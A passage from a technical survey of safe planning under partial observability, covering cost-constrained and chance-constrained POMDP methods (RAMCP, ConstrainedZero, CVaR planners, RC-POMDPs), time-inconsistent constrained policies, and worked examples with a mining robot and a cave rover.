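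A policy that meets the limit in the window model may exceed it in reality by up to $\delta(l)$. Zaccaria and colleagues therefore tighten the limit from $c$ to $c - \delta(l)$, so that every policy that meets the tightened limit in the window model meets the original limit in reality. This requires a policy whose cost is more than $2\delta(l)$ below the original limit. The loss in reward then shrinks to zero as the window grows.

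Their algorithm alternates between shifting the policy towards actions that look better under the current Lagrange multiplier and updating the multiplier, which it raises if the expected cost is above the limit and lowers otherwise. The algorithm can cap the multiplier because its best value is bounded. If some policy costs $\xi$ less than the limit, the best value is at most the reward lost by switching to that policy, divided by $\xi$. For the mining robot, switching permanently to safe mode loses 3.75 in reward and saves 0.05 in cost, which gives exactly 75.

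After $K$ rounds, the part of the error that comes from stopping early is proportional to $1/\sqrt{K}$. Errors from the short window and from estimating values remain. This bound is the first for learning in constrained POMDPs to limit both lost reward and excess cost after a finite number of rounds. It applies to the average over all $K$ policies the algorithm produces, so the last policy could be much worse. To benefit from the bound, an agent can draw one of the $K$ policies at random before each run.

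Zaccaria and colleagues tested the algorithm on a 7-by-7 grid in which an agent has to reach a goal and limit its time on unsafe squares. The agent receives one of five observations, such as "edge" or "near-hazard", and 10% of the time the observation is random. The limit on expected discounted cost was 0.692. An approximately optimal policy that used full beliefs earned 3.426 within this limit. Without the limit, the best average reward was about 3.898, at a cost of 1.302, and an agent that could see its position earned 4.162 within the limit. After 10,000 rounds, the learned policies gave these averages:

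| Past actions remembered | Reward | Cost | Excess over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.599 | 1.374 | 99% |
| 1 | 1.885 | 1.233 | 78% |
| 2 | 2.750 | 1.023 | 48% |
| 3 | 3.175 | 0.991 | 43% |
| 4 | 3.329 | 0.929 | 34% |

Longer windows raised reward and lowered cost, as the theory predicts, but every version exceeded the limit. With four remembered actions, the constrained learner still reduced cost by more than 40% and gave up only 6% of the reward, compared with an unconstrained learner that earned 3.534 at a cost of about 1.614.

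These experiments did not tighten the limit by $\delta(l)$, because $\kappa$ was unknown. Even if $\kappa$ had been known, the theoretical margin would probably have been too large to use. With a discount factor of 0.9, $\delta(l)$ is $200(1-\kappa)^l$. In the window model with three remembered actions, the safest policy's cost was about 0.475 below the limit, so $\delta(l)$ would have to be below roughly 0.24. If $\kappa$ were 0.5, the agent would have to remember ten actions and learn what to do in about 50 trillion possible windows.

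Zaccaria and colleagues also tried a cruder way of tightening the cost limit, with values between 0.573 and 0.336 for a memory of three actions. Stricter limits lowered both the real cost and the reward. A designer could choose such a margin by trial and error in a simulator, but the simulator's measurements would then be the only evidence that the policy meets the intended cost limit.

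## Limits on the probability of a bad outcome

A limit on average cost restricts the probability of a large loss only indirectly. A chance constraint limits that probability itself. It can apply to a set $F$ of bad states, which the agent may enter with probability at most $\Delta$. It can also apply to the total payoff, which may fall below a floor $\tau$ with probability at most $\alpha$:

$$\Pr_\pi(\text{the run ever enters } F)\le \Delta, \qquad \Pr_\pi\Big(\sum_{t}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t) < \tau\Big)\le \alpha.$$

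Santana, Thiébaux and Williams (2016), in *RAO*, use the first form and call the probability on its left side the execution risk. Chatterjee, Elgyütt and colleagues (2018), in *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives*, give the first algorithm for the second form. If the permitted probability is zero, the two forms become the bans and payoff floors of the earlier sections.

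A chance constraint is often easier to choose than a penalty. Industries such as aviation and finance already state their requirements as target failure probabilities, as Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues point out in *ConstrainedZero* (2024).

### The mining robot with a 5% allowance

Suppose the mining robot's payoff may fall below 5 in at most 5% of runs. These are the policies that matter:

| Policy | Expected value | Probability of a payoff below 5 |
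|---|---|---|
| Type-1 mining at once | 45 | 10% |
| Safe mode once, then type-1 mining | 39 | 4% |
| Safe mode twice, then type-1 mining | 37.8 | 1.6% |
| Safe mode three times, then type-1 mining | 37.56 | 0.64% |
| Safe mode forever | 37.5 | 2.56% |
| Safe mode twice, then sense | 37 | 0 |

The best deterministic policy is to use safe mode once and then mine for type 1, which averages 39. As with a limit on average cost, the robot can do better by choosing a policy at random before it starts. The previous section's coin toss between immediate type-1 mining and safe mode forever no longer qualifies, because safe mode can also fail four times in a row, and the coin toss misses the floor in about 6.3% of runs.

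Under the best lottery, the robot mines for type 1 immediately with probability 0.466 and otherwise tries safe mode three times first. This lottery reaches the 5% limit and averages about 41.03. If the limit covered only mining in the wrong mode, the coin toss would be allowed and the average would be 41.25, so also counting losses from delay lowers the average by about 0.22.

### Turning a payoff floor into a set of bad states

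A planner that limits the probability of reaching bad states can also limit the probability that the payoff falls below a floor $\tau$, if the state includes the payoff so far. Chatterjee and colleagues replace each state $s$ with a triple $(s, i, x)$, where $i$ is the number of steps taken and $x$ is the discounted payoff collected. The bad states are the triples at the final step $N$ with $x < \tau$. A run ends in one of them exactly when its payoff over $N$ steps is below $\tau$, so the two probabilities are equal.

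This requires a final step, and the original problem may have none. Discounting again allows the planner to stop early. Let $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ be the largest and smallest one-step rewards. For a tolerated error $\varepsilon$, it is enough to choose $N$ so that

$$\gamma^{N}\,\big|\max\{0,r_{\max}\}-\min\{0,r_{\min}\}\big| \le (1-\gamma)\,\frac{\varepsilon}{2}$$

and to solve the $N$-step problem with a floor of $\tau - \varepsilon/2$. The resulting policy keeps the probability of a payoff below $\tau-\varepsilon$ within the limit, and its average is at most $\varepsilon$ below the best possible. For the mining robot and an error of 0.1, twelve steps are enough. The floor then becomes 4.95 instead of 5, which makes no difference because no run pays an amount between the two.

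The larger state space can be a serious problem. The robot's total payoff takes only a few values, but in other problems every history might lead to a different total, and the number of triples then grows exponentially with the horizon.

### RAO\* and the risk it has not yet found

RAO\* finds the best deterministic policy that satisfies a chance constraint over a finite horizon. It starts from the initial belief and explores the beliefs that could follow. At each stage, it picks the policy that looks best on the beliefs explored so far, then explores further along that policy. *Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation* (2026) describes the search as using bounds on both reward and risk.

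RAO\* uses an optimistic bound on the risk at each unexplored belief, never above the lowest risk attainable there. If a branch exceeds the risk limit even on this estimate, RAO\* can discard it without losing an acceptable policy. Santana and colleagues tested the method on restoring power after a fault and on planning for autonomous science agents.

The same optimism is a problem if the search stops early, because the policy may lead to situations whose risk the search has not yet counted. Chatterjee and colleagues show this with a small example in which the agent sees the state. The first step leads to state $t$ or state $u$ with equal probability. In $u$, the agent always loses 50. In $t$, it can choose action $a$, which yields 10, or action $b$, which yields a reward of 10,000 or a loss of 100 with equal probability. The floor is 1, and the agent is allowed to fall below it with probability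 at most 2/3.

Suppose the search has explored everything except what follows $u$, and the simplest optimistic estimate sets the risk there to zero. Choosing $b$ then appears to have a risk of $\tfrac12\times\tfrac12 = 1/4$, well within the limit, and it has by far the higher reward. But every run through $u$ also misses the floor, so the true risk is $1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4$. RAO\* would explore $u$ and reject $b$ if it had enough time, but it may not in a robot that has to act within a tenth of a second.

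The example also shows how much an agent can lose by using only deterministic policies. The discount factor is 1/2 and the rewards arrive after two steps, so always choosing $a$ gives an average of −5. Choosing $b$ with probability 2/3 whenever the agent reaches $t$ brings the risk to exactly 2/3 and the average to about 407.

### RAMCP and a pessimistic bound

Chatterjee and colleagues' planner, RAMCP, adapts POMCP, as G-POMCP does. Whenever a simulated run reaches the horizon with a payoff at or above the floor, RAMCP adds the run's history to a second tree, the explicit tree. It calculates beliefs and observation probabilities exactly for the histories in this tree, instead of estimating them from particles. RAMCP counts everything it has not explored as a failure.

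Each history $h$ in the explicit tree has an upper bound $U(h)$ on the lowest risk attainable from there. The bound is 0 for a completed history that has met the floor and 1 for anything outside the tree. For an action $a$, RAMCP computes

$$U_a(h) = 1 - \sum_o \Pr(o\mid h,a)\,\big(1-U(hao)\big),$$

where $hao$ is the history after action $a$ and observation $o$. The bound $U(h)$ is the smallest of these values over all actions. It can only fall as the planner finds more successful runs. For the mining robot with a floor of 5, it might fall like this:

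| Successful run that the planner has just found | Bound on the risk at the start |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Safe mode works at the first attempt | 0.4 |
| Type-1 mining works at once | 0.1 |
| Safe mode fails once, then type-1 mining works | 0.04 |
| Matching mode works after either sensor reading | 0 |

After the simulations, RAMCP solves a linear program over the explicit tree. The program maximises the average payoff, using POMCP's estimates for branches that leave the tree, and requires the agent to reach successful histories with probability at least $1-\alpha$. RAMCP scales up the credit for reaching the end of a successful history to cancel the discounting, so this requirement applies to the true probability of success.

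If the robot had to act when the bound was 0.04, the best lottery in the tree would have it start with type-1 mining with probability 1/6, and otherwise use safe mode once before type-1 mining. This lottery averages 40 and has a risk of 5%. More search would raise the average to 41.03.

The linear program also gives the risk that the agent may still take after each possible observation. Once the agent has acted, this risk becomes the new limit, and RAMCP updates the floor the same way G-POMCP updates its remaining requirement. RAMCP then keeps only the part of each tree that follows the actual history and starts simulating again.

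Let $u$ be the bound at the start after the first round of simulations. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that the probability of missing the floor is at most $\max\{u,\alpha\}$, however early the search stops. If $u$ is above the permitted risk, RAMCP can report that it has not found an acceptable policy, and it chooses the action with the lowest bound. The guarantee is weak when time is short, because $u$ may still be close to 1, but the designer knows $u$ before the robot moves.

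### Hallway experiments

Chatterjee and colleagues tested RAMCP on mazes in which a robot does not know its position or heading and senses only nearby walls. Some squares contain tasks that may earn a reward or incur a penalty, and traps can spin the robot around. The largest maze problem has 67,584 states. RAMCP had 5 seconds for its first decision and 0.1 seconds for each later one. The researchers ran it 1,000 times for each permitted level of risk.

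Average payoffs tended to fall as the limit became stricter. Chatterjee and colleagues attribute the exceptions to the search having too little time in the larger problems. The exact belief updates take most of the computation. Approximating them with particles would be faster but would weaken the guarantee.

They also changed the final step of the planner so that it chose the best deterministic policy in the tree:

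| Problem | Permitted risk | Deterministic policy | Randomised policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway, 67,584 states | 0.41 | 645.0 | 1,166.8 |
| Hallway, 7,680 states | 0.30 | 107.5 | 695.8 |

Randomising nearly doubled the average payoff in the first problem and multiplied it by more than six in the second, but the limits on the probability of failure were very loose. A designer who permits failure in one run in a thousand has much less risk to distribute, and the experiments do not show how much randomising would raise the average payoff under such a strict limit.

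### ConstrainedZero and learned estimates of risk

Exact beliefs are impractical when the state consists of continuous quantities such as position and speed. ConstrainedZero, a planner by Moss and colleagues, uses approximate beliefs and trains a neural network to estimate the risk. It extends BetaZero, which applies the method of the chess and Go program AlphaZero to POMDPs. The network receives the mean and spread of the belief and estimates the future reward, which actions are promising, and the probability of failure from then on. To train the failure estimate, Moss and colleagues run many episodes and label each step by whether the episode fails at that step or later.

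When the agent has to act, it searches a tree of possible futures and uses the network wherever the tree ends. If an action has an immediate failure probability $p$ and the estimated probability of a later failure is $p'$, the combined risk is

$$p + (1-p)\,p'.$$

The formula assumes that the two failures are independent. Under partial observability, they may share a hidden cause. If a defect with probability 0.1 makes both steps fail, the formula gives 0.19, but the true risk is 0.1.

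The planner chooses only among actions whose estimated risk is below a threshold. Every action may look too risky, especially early in training, so the threshold adapts during the search. It rises by $\eta(1-\Delta)$ when the estimated risk of the action just tried exceeds it and falls by $\eta\Delta$ otherwise, where $\eta$ sets the step size and $\Delta$ is the designer's limit. With a limit of 1%, each rise is 99 times as large as each fall. The planner also keeps the threshold high enough to leave at least one action available. The threshold it applies can exceed the designer's limit but never goes below it.

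Moss and colleagues tested the planner on three tasks. In the first, an agent has to stop at a certain point on a line but can see its position clearly only in a lit area some distance away. The second is avoiding collisions between aircraft, and the third is injecting carbon dioxide underground without leaks. The table compares ConstrainedZero with a version whose threshold stays fixed at the limit:

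| Task | Permitted risk | Failures | Return | Failures, fixed threshold | Return, fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a position | 1% | 1% | 13.07 | 66% | 27.47 |
| Aircraft | 1% | 0% | −0.74 | 3% | −1.00 |
| Carbon storage | 5% | 5% | 2.62 | 69% | 6.18 |

Surprisingly, a threshold that can only be looser than a fixed one leads to fewer failures. Moss and colleagues explain that a fixed threshold cannot adjust to what the planner learns about its actions. A more specific reason may be that their formula gives every action above the threshold a score of zero. If all actions are above a fixed threshold, a slightly risky action gets the same score as a very risky one.

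On the first task, BetaZero was also tested with failure penalties between 10 and 1,000. No penalty gave it a better combination of safety and return than ConstrainedZero achieved without penalty tuning.

The evidence for the 1% limits is thin because each result comes from 100 runs. A planner that failed 3% of the time would have about a 5% chance of completing 100 runs without a failure. ConstrainedZero also lacks a guarantee like RAMCP's. Its risk estimates may be wrong, and Moss and colleagues acknowledge that adapting the threshold can cause departures from the target.

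### Certifying a policy from samples

A learned policy can come with a guarantee if the agent sees the state and the learner allows for errors in its data. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, limit the probability that a run's discounted cost exceeds a budget $d$. To check a policy, they track the remaining budget $b$ and calculate backwards from a final step the probability $q$ that it will run out:

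$$q(s,b,h) = \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,q(s',b',h+1).$$

Here $h$ is the current step, $a$ is the policy's action, and $b'$ is the budget left after subtracting the action's cost. At the final step, $q$ is 1 if the budget has run out and 0 otherwise. The method rounds the initial budget down and every cost up, so rounding can only make the method more conservative.

Because the true transition probabilities $P$ are unknown, Lu and Yi build sets of plausible probabilities around the observed frequencies and use the worst member at each step. If the sets contain the true probabilities, the calculated risk is at least the true risk for every policy in the class. The learner can therefore reuse one batch of data for all of these policies, including the one it finally selects.

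Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of samples required is proportional to

$$\frac{|S|\,|A|}{1-\gamma}\left[\Big(\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\,\varepsilon}\Big)^{2} + \Big(\frac{1}{\rho}\Big)^{2}\right].$$

The first term accounts for the samples needed to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best return. The second accounts for those needed to certify safety, where $\rho$ is the margin by which the comparison policy stays below the permitted risk. Halving $\rho$ quadruples the second term. Lu and Yi also prove that no learner can succeed with substantially fewer samples in the worst case.

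The method was tested on a battery in a simulated power grid with 14 nodes. The policy had to keep the probability that line overloads exceeded a budget of 0.3 to at most 15%. A second learner instead limited the average overload to 0.045, which implies the same 15% limit because $0.045/0.3 = 0.15$. With 1,500 samples per state and action, the new method returned a policy in 59 of 60 trials, while the second learner returned none with 10,000 or fewer. With 5,000 samples, the new method found the best deterministic policy in every trial, with a return of 4.464. The second learner reached 4.455 with a million samples. The returns differ by about 0.2%, so the new method's main benefit in this test was that it needed far less data.

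The guarantee covers only deterministic policies and problems in which each action has a limited number of possible results. It also assumes that a planner can solve the constrained problem after the data have been collected. Extending it to POMDPs would be difficult because the bound grows with the number of states, and the states would become beliefs.

### Policies that fail on purpose

A chance constraint can make it optimal for an agent to fail deliberately when failure has a low cost. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two actions, one that has no cost and always fails, and another that has a cost of 1 and succeeds half the time. If the agent must succeed with probability at least 25%, the policy with the lowest expected cost chooses each action half the time. The agent then fails deliberately in half of its runs,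 even though each successful run still has a cost of 1, the same as if it always chose the second action.

Counting the savings from failed runs may be acceptable when a failure is reversible, such as letting an office get a little too warm, but it makes no sense for an airline to count the fuel saved by a crash. Schmid and colleagues therefore minimise only the cost of successful runs, and add the cost so far to the state so that standard methods can solve the problem. When several policies are equally good, a second calculation can pick the safest. In the example, the agent then always tries and succeeds half the time.

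The two approaches were compared on delivery robots that had to reach a target with probability 0.6. In a map with a narrow gap between obstacles, the standard policy sometimes stayed near its starting point and otherwise took a long, safe route. Its successful runs had an average cost of 16.23. The new policy headed for the gap and sometimes crashed, but its successful runs had an average cost of 14.31. In the simplest map, the costs were 16.38 for the standard policy and 16.23 for the new one, so the benefit depends on whether a risky shortcut exists.

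The robots in these tests could see their state. The mining robot had no incentive to fail on purpose, because a failed run earned it nothing.

### How bad the bad outcomes are

A chance constraint on losses above 5 treats a loss of 10 in the same way as a loss of 1,000. If each occurs with probability 4%, a limit of 5% permits both. The usual remedy is to limit the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average loss in the worst cases. For a loss $Z$ and a confidence level $\beta$, its definition is

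$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(Z) = \inf_{\eta}\left\{\eta + \frac{1}{1-\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(Z-\eta,0)\big]\right\}.$$

At $\beta = 0.95$, the conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst 5% of cases. If 4% of cases have a loss and the rest have none, the worst 5% consists of that 4% and another 1% with zero loss. The CVaR is therefore 8 if the loss is 10, and 800 if the loss is 1,000.

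For payoffs, the corresponding quantity is the average of the lowest 5%. The mining robot's policies rank differently on this measure:

| Policy | Expected value | Probability of a payoff below 5 | Average of the lowest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best lottery under the 5% limit | 41.03 | 5% | 0 |
| Safe mode once, then type-1 mining | 39 | 4% | 5 |
| Safe mode twice, then type-1 mining | 37.8 | 1.6% | 8.5 |
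| Safe mode forever | 37.5 | 2.56% | 4.25 |
| Safe mode twice, then sense | 37 | 0 | 6.25 |

Requiring the lowest 5% of payoffs to average at least 5 excludes the lottery and lowers the best attainable average payoff to 39. It also implies the original chance constraint, because if more than 5% of payoffs were below 5, the lowest 5% would all be below 5, and so would their average. It does not imply a hard floor, since using safe mode twice and then mining for type 1 has a higher average over its lowest 5% than sensing after two failures, even though it sometimes gives a payoff of zero.

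*Risk-Constrained Belief-Space Optimization for Safe Control under Latent Uncertainty* (Enwerem, Baras and Belta, 2026) uses a CVaR limit for a robot arm that has to put a box into a partly filled shelf. The camera's estimate of the slot's position has a standard deviation of 12 mm, while the box has 8.75 mm of clearance on each side. The controller represents its belief as 16 possible slot positions, simulates candidate movements for each, and penalises movements whose worst cases come too close to a collision or an excessive force.

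In 11 simulated trials per setting, the controller succeeded 55% of the time at $\beta = 0.5$, 73% at 0.9 and 82% at 0.95. The box hit the shelf in 27% of trials at the lowest setting and in none at the other two. A simpler controller that planned for the average slot position succeeded about half the time. More caution helped the robot finish the task, but the gap between 55% and 82% is only three trials. The simpler controller also differed in several ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of CVaR.

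The guarantee is also weaker in practice than in theory. Enwerem and colleagues prove that an exact CVaR limit keeps each planned movement safe with probability at least $\beta$. Over $T$ rounds of planning, the guaranteed probability of staying safe falls to $1 - T(1-\beta)$. At $\beta = 0.95$, this reaches zero after 20 rounds, or one second at the intended speed. The actual controller only approximates the limit, and with 16 positions, the worst 5% is a single position. The controller also takes about 1.2 seconds to compute each 0.05-second step, so it is not yet fast enough for a real arm.

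Other planners use CVaR as part of the objective. *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function* (2026) adapts three tree-search planners to average over only the worst fraction of possible outcomes at each step. On standard test problems, the adapted planners had less severe bad outcomes than the originals. For one of the three, Sparse Sampling, the paper bounds the estimation error after a finite number of simulations. The caution compounds across steps, so a planner that considers the worst 10% at each of two steps may base its choice on outcomes with a probability of only 1%. A designer therefore cannot tell directly from the setting what fraction of whole runs it covers.

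*Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) applies CVaR only to the current step's cost, over the states the agent considers possible. If wrong-mode mining costs 1, immediate type-1 mining has an expected cost of 0.1, but its average cost over the worst 20% of the belief is 0.5. Any ordinary planner can use this cost without changes, and the designer does not have to classify outcomes as safe or dangerous. But because the calculation treats each step separately, it does not by itself limit the probability or size of a large loss over the whole run.

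## Why a policy can break its cost limit midway

A constrained POMDP limits only the expected cost calculated at the start. After a discouraging observation, the expected remaining cost can be far above the limit, and the optimal policy may still go ahead, even if an option with a lower expected cost is available. An agent that replanned at that point under the same limit would choose differently. Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent. *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation* (Carpentier, Chancelier and De Lara, 2022) defines a solution as time-consistent if, at every later stage, its remaining part is still optimal for the problem the agent then faces.

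An agent that only maximises its average payoff does not have this problem. If a better continuation existed after some history, the agent could have included it in the original plan and raised the average payoff. This is Bellman's principle of optimality, and dynamic programming depends on it. The argument fails under a cost limit because the better continuation might have pushed the average cost over the limit.

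### The rover in the cave

Ho and colleagues show the problem with the rover from the first section. It can drive through tunnel A, which has the higher reward but is rocky with probability 0.5, or through tunnel B, which is certainly clear. Driving over rocks damages the wheels at a cost of 10, and the limit on expected cost is 5. Suppose the rover takes one reading with its sensor, which is right 80% of the time. After a reading of "rocky", tunnel A has an expected cost of $0.8 \times 10 = 8$. After "clear", it has an expected cost of 2. The two readings are equally likely, so a rover that enters A after either one has an expected cost of

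$$0.5 \times 8 + 0.5 \times 2 = 5,$$

which is exactly the limit. Since A pays more, this is the best policy. In half of all runs, the rover drives into a tunnel that is 80% likely to be rocky, although it knows that the other one is clear. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction".

They also give a simplified version with exact rewards and no discounting. At the start, the rover can take route B, which earns 10 and has a cost of 5, or it can drive up to tunnel A, take a reading and choose again. Going through A earns 12. The best plan is to drive up to A and enter it regardless of the reading, which earns 12 at an expected cost of 5.

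Now suppose the rover plans again after reading "rocky". It has incurred no cost so far, so its limit is still 5. Entering A would cost 8 on average, so the rover switches to B, which now earns much less than it would have at the start. In simulations, a planner that recomputed its policy at every step earned only 6.12 on average, while taking route B immediately would have earned 10. The rover instead drove up to A to begin a plan that it abandoned about half the time.

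The plan worth 12 is deterministic, so the problem doesn't depend on randomised policies, but they can cause it too. When the mining robot's coin lands heads, its risk of failure is 10%, above the 5% limit, so a robot that planned again before acting would toss the coin again.

The example also shows why ordinary dynamic programming fails. It finds the best continuation after each history separately, but whether the rover can incur a cost of 8 after "rocky" depends on its expected cost after "clear". If that expected cost were 3 instead of 2, the average would be 5.5 and the plan would exceed the limit.

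### Haviv's objection and a reply

Moshe Haviv had found the same fault in problems where the agent sees the state. His *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) shows that a limit on how often the agent visits certain states can make the only optimal policy violate Bellman's principle. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) reproduces his example and responds to it.

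The agent first moves to either region 1 or a junction, with equal probability. In region 1, it gets no reward and spends 20% of its time in bad states. At the junction, it can choose region 2, which gives a reward of 10 per step, or region 3, which gives 20 per step but puts the agent in bad states 10% of the time. On average, the agent may spend at most 12.5% of its time in bad states. If it plans to choose region 3, its average is $(0.2 + 0.1)/2 = 0.15$, which exceeds the limit, so it has to plan for region 2. An agent that began at the junction would choose region 3, because 10% is within the limit.

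The rover takes too much risk after bad luck because good luck would have offset the cost. Haviv's agent has the opposite problem, giving up half its reward to make up for a misfortune it already knows it has escaped. Haviv concludes that this form of constraint is faulty.

Chong and colleagues reply that the policy is still optimal at the junction, but for a different limit. Let $c$ be the original limit, $q$ the probability of reaching the junction, and $m$ the average cost if the agent ends up elsewhere. The limit that remains at the junction is

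$$c' = \frac{c-(1-q)\,m}{q}.$$

The remaining limit here is $(0.125 - 0.5 \times 0.2)/0.5 = 0.05$. Region 3 exceeds this and region 2 does not, so the agent that planned from the start is right to choose region 2. Chong and colleagues prove the general result for long-run averages, under conditions that amount to the existence of a suitable Lagrange multiplier. They argue that Bellman's principle never required the agent to face the same problem at every stage, and that the agent has already used part of its limit on the way.

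The same arithmetic gives the rover a limit of $(5 - 0.5 \times 2)/0.5 = 8$ after a reading of "rocky", which is just enough to enter tunnel A. The reply explains why the rover enters tunnel A but does not make that choice any more sensible. Chong and colleagues recognise this difficulty and illustrate it with an example called "Squander or save".

In that example, a person enters a lottery and wants to be broke at most 30% of the time on average. If they lose, they can buy a yacht, which leaves them broke 40% of the time, or not buy it, which leaves them broke 20% of the time. If they win, they can squander the money or save it. Losing is by far the likelier result, so the yacht is out of the question. That leaves some of the limit unused, and all of it goes to the winner. With a probability $\varepsilon$ of winning, the winner's limit is

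$$\frac{0.3-0.2(1-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon} = 0.2 + \frac{0.1}{\varepsilon}.$$

With a 10% chance of winning, the winner's limit on the probability of being broke is 1.2, and with a 1% chance it is 10.2. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the winner has no effective limit and the best policy is to squander everything. The less likely a situation is, the less the original limit restrains the agent there. Chong and colleagues accept Haviv's earlier argument that this form of constraint is a problem.

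### Limits on each run's average

Haviv's remedy is a sample-path constraint, which requires the long-run average cost to stay below the limit with probability one. Ross and Varadarajan's earlier *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints* (1989) found that such constraints lead to different policies from limits on expected cost in many but not all problems. Under a sample-path constraint, the lottery winner is no longer allowed to squander the money. In a variant of the example where a rich person can afford a yacht, the winner is still allowed to buy one, but the loser is not.

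However, the remedy fails in Haviv's own example. Half of the runs end in region 1, where the agent is in bad states 20% of the time whatever it does, so no policy is acceptable. Chong and colleagues therefore propose limiting only what the agent's decisions can affect. They would apply the 12.5% limit in regions 2 and 3 but not in region 1. The agent then chooses region 3 whether it plans from the start or at the junction.

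This solves the inconsistency but gives up the original limit, since the agent now spends 15% of its time in bad states on average. That is reasonable if the designer wants to judge the agent's choices and regards region 1 as bad luck. But some designers have to keep total harm below 12.5%, perhaps because a regulator has set that figure for a whole fleet. The policy that chooses region 2 is then correct, and an agent that replanned with a fresh limit at the junction would break the rule.

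### Making the limit part of the state

An agent can avoid changing its plan midway if it keeps track of its limit as the limit changes. Carpentier and colleagues add the limit to the state and let the agent set a new limit for each possible next event, as long as the new limits average to the current one. The rover, for example, could replace its limit of 5 with 8 after "rocky" and 2 after "clear". They prove that dynamic programming on this larger state gives time-consistent solutions if the random disturbances are independent and take finitely many values.

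A fixed Lagrange multiplier does not guarantee that a policy will stay within its cost limit when it is reassessed midway. The right multiplier depends on the initial state and limit, so an agent that faces the same limit from a later state will usually need a different one. Carpentier and colleagues use the example of a dam manager who sells electricity for twelve periods and must have at least a 90% chance of finishing with enough water. After a few dry periods, the multiplier that enforced this requirement at the start may no longer do so.

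Chow and Pavone (2015), in *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, use the same idea for a wider class of risk limits and try it on "Squander or save". In their version, the chance of winning is 10% and the probability of bankruptcy may be at most 0.3:

| Result and choice | Satisfaction | Probability of bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| Win, squander | 50 | 1 |
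| Win, save | 30 | 0.05 |
| Lose, squander | 20 | 0.4 |
| Lose, save | 10 | 0.2 |

Squandering the money only after a win gives an average satisfaction of 14 and leads to bankruptcy with probability $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.28$, which is within the limit. Chow and Pavone are therefore mistaken in concluding that the best policy is to save in both cases, which gives an average satisfaction of 12. By their own formula for updating the limit, the winner's new limit would be 1.02, so a winner who planned again would still squander the money.

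Time consistency is therefore not enough to prevent self-destructive behaviour. It guarantees that the agent follows its plan, but under that plan the agent may still accept near-certain harm in an unlikely situation. To prevent that, the designer has to stop the agent from shifting its allowance between possible futures.

### Recursively constrained POMDPs

Ho and colleagues do this with the recursively constrained POMDP (RC-POMDP). It has the same states, rewards, costs and limit $c$ as a constrained POMDP, but the limit applies after every history the agent can reach. Let $W(h_t)$ be the discounted cost that the agent has expected to incur on the way to history $h_t$, and let $V_C^\pi(h_t)$ be its expected cost from then on. The policy must satisfy

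$$W(h_t) + \gamma^t\, V_C^\pi(h_t) \le c \quad\text{for every reachable } h_t.$$

Equivalently, the expected remaining cost must never exceed an allowance that starts at $c$. After each action, the agent subtracts the action's expected cost from the allowance and divides the rest by $\gamma$, as in Kim and colleagues' planner. That planner uses the allowance to guide its search and can reset it to a higher value by lottery. In an RC-POMDP, the allowance is itself a constraint, and it does not depend on the costs the agent would incur after other observations.

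After a reading of "rocky", the rover still has an allowance of 5, so it may not enter tunnel A at an expected cost of 8. In the simplified version, its best policy is now to take route B at the start, for a reward of 10. (Without a reading, entering A would have an expected cost of 5 and would be acceptable, so free information can hurt this agent, as a later section explains.)

Ho and colleagues prove that if any policy satisfies these limits, some deterministic policy is optimal. Suppose a policy chooses between two actions at random. The two actions lead to different histories, and the limit applies to each history, so each action must lead to a plan that satisfies the limit by itself. The agent can therefore always take the better action without losing expected value.

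They also prove that Bellman's principle holds if the state consists of the belief and the allowance. After any two histories with the same belief and allowance, the planner faces the same problem and can solve it without considering other branches. Repeated dynamic programming updates converge to the best attainable reward if the initial values correctly identify the pairs of belief and allowance from which an acceptable policy exists, though finding those pairs can be the hard part.

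The new rule can lower the average reward. For the mining robot with a limit of 0.05 on the discounted cost of failure, the best constrained policy was a lottery with an average reward of 41.25. An RC-POMDP excludes it because immediate type-1 mining has an expected cost of 0.1, which is above the limit. If safe mode fails once, the allowance rises from 0.05 to 0.1, and type-1 mining becomes acceptable. The robot's best policy under the RC-POMDP is therefore to try safe mode once before it guesses, for an average reward of 39.

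Waiting lets the robot take a larger risk because the limit covers discounted cost, so a failure one step later counts only half as much. If failures count in full whenever they happen, the allowance stays at 0.05 and the robot can never guess. It then stays in safe mode forever, averages 37.5 and uses none of the 5% risk the designer was willing to accept.

### How ARCS searches for a policy

Ho and colleagues' algorithm, ARCS, first looks for the policy with the lowest expected cost, regardless of reward. If even this policy would exceed the allowance after some history, the agent must never reach that history.

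ARCS then builds a tree of possible histories. For each one, it stores the belief, the allowance, and upper and lower bounds on the reward and cost attainable from there. It repeats three steps. First it samples new histories. About half the time, it follows the actions with the highest upper bounds on reward and the observations that contribute most to the gap between the reward bounds at the start. Otherwise it picks actions and observations at random. Next it updates the bounds, working back to the start and choosing only among actions whose expected cost is within the allowance. Finally it prunes histories from which no acceptable policy exists and actions that cannot be optimal.

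At the edge of the tree, the agent falls back on the cheapest policy, and ARCS has to show that this policy will stay within the allowance. If its expected cost in one step is never more than $C_{\max}$, it stays within an allowance of $d$ for at least

$$k=\left\lfloor \frac{\log\!\big(1-(1-\gamma)\,d/C_{\max}\big)}{\log \gamma}\right\rfloor$$

steps. With an allowance of 5, a maximum cost of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.9, this guarantees 6 steps. The guarantee lasts forever only if the allowance is at least $C_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 in this case, or if the cheapest policy has no further cost at all.

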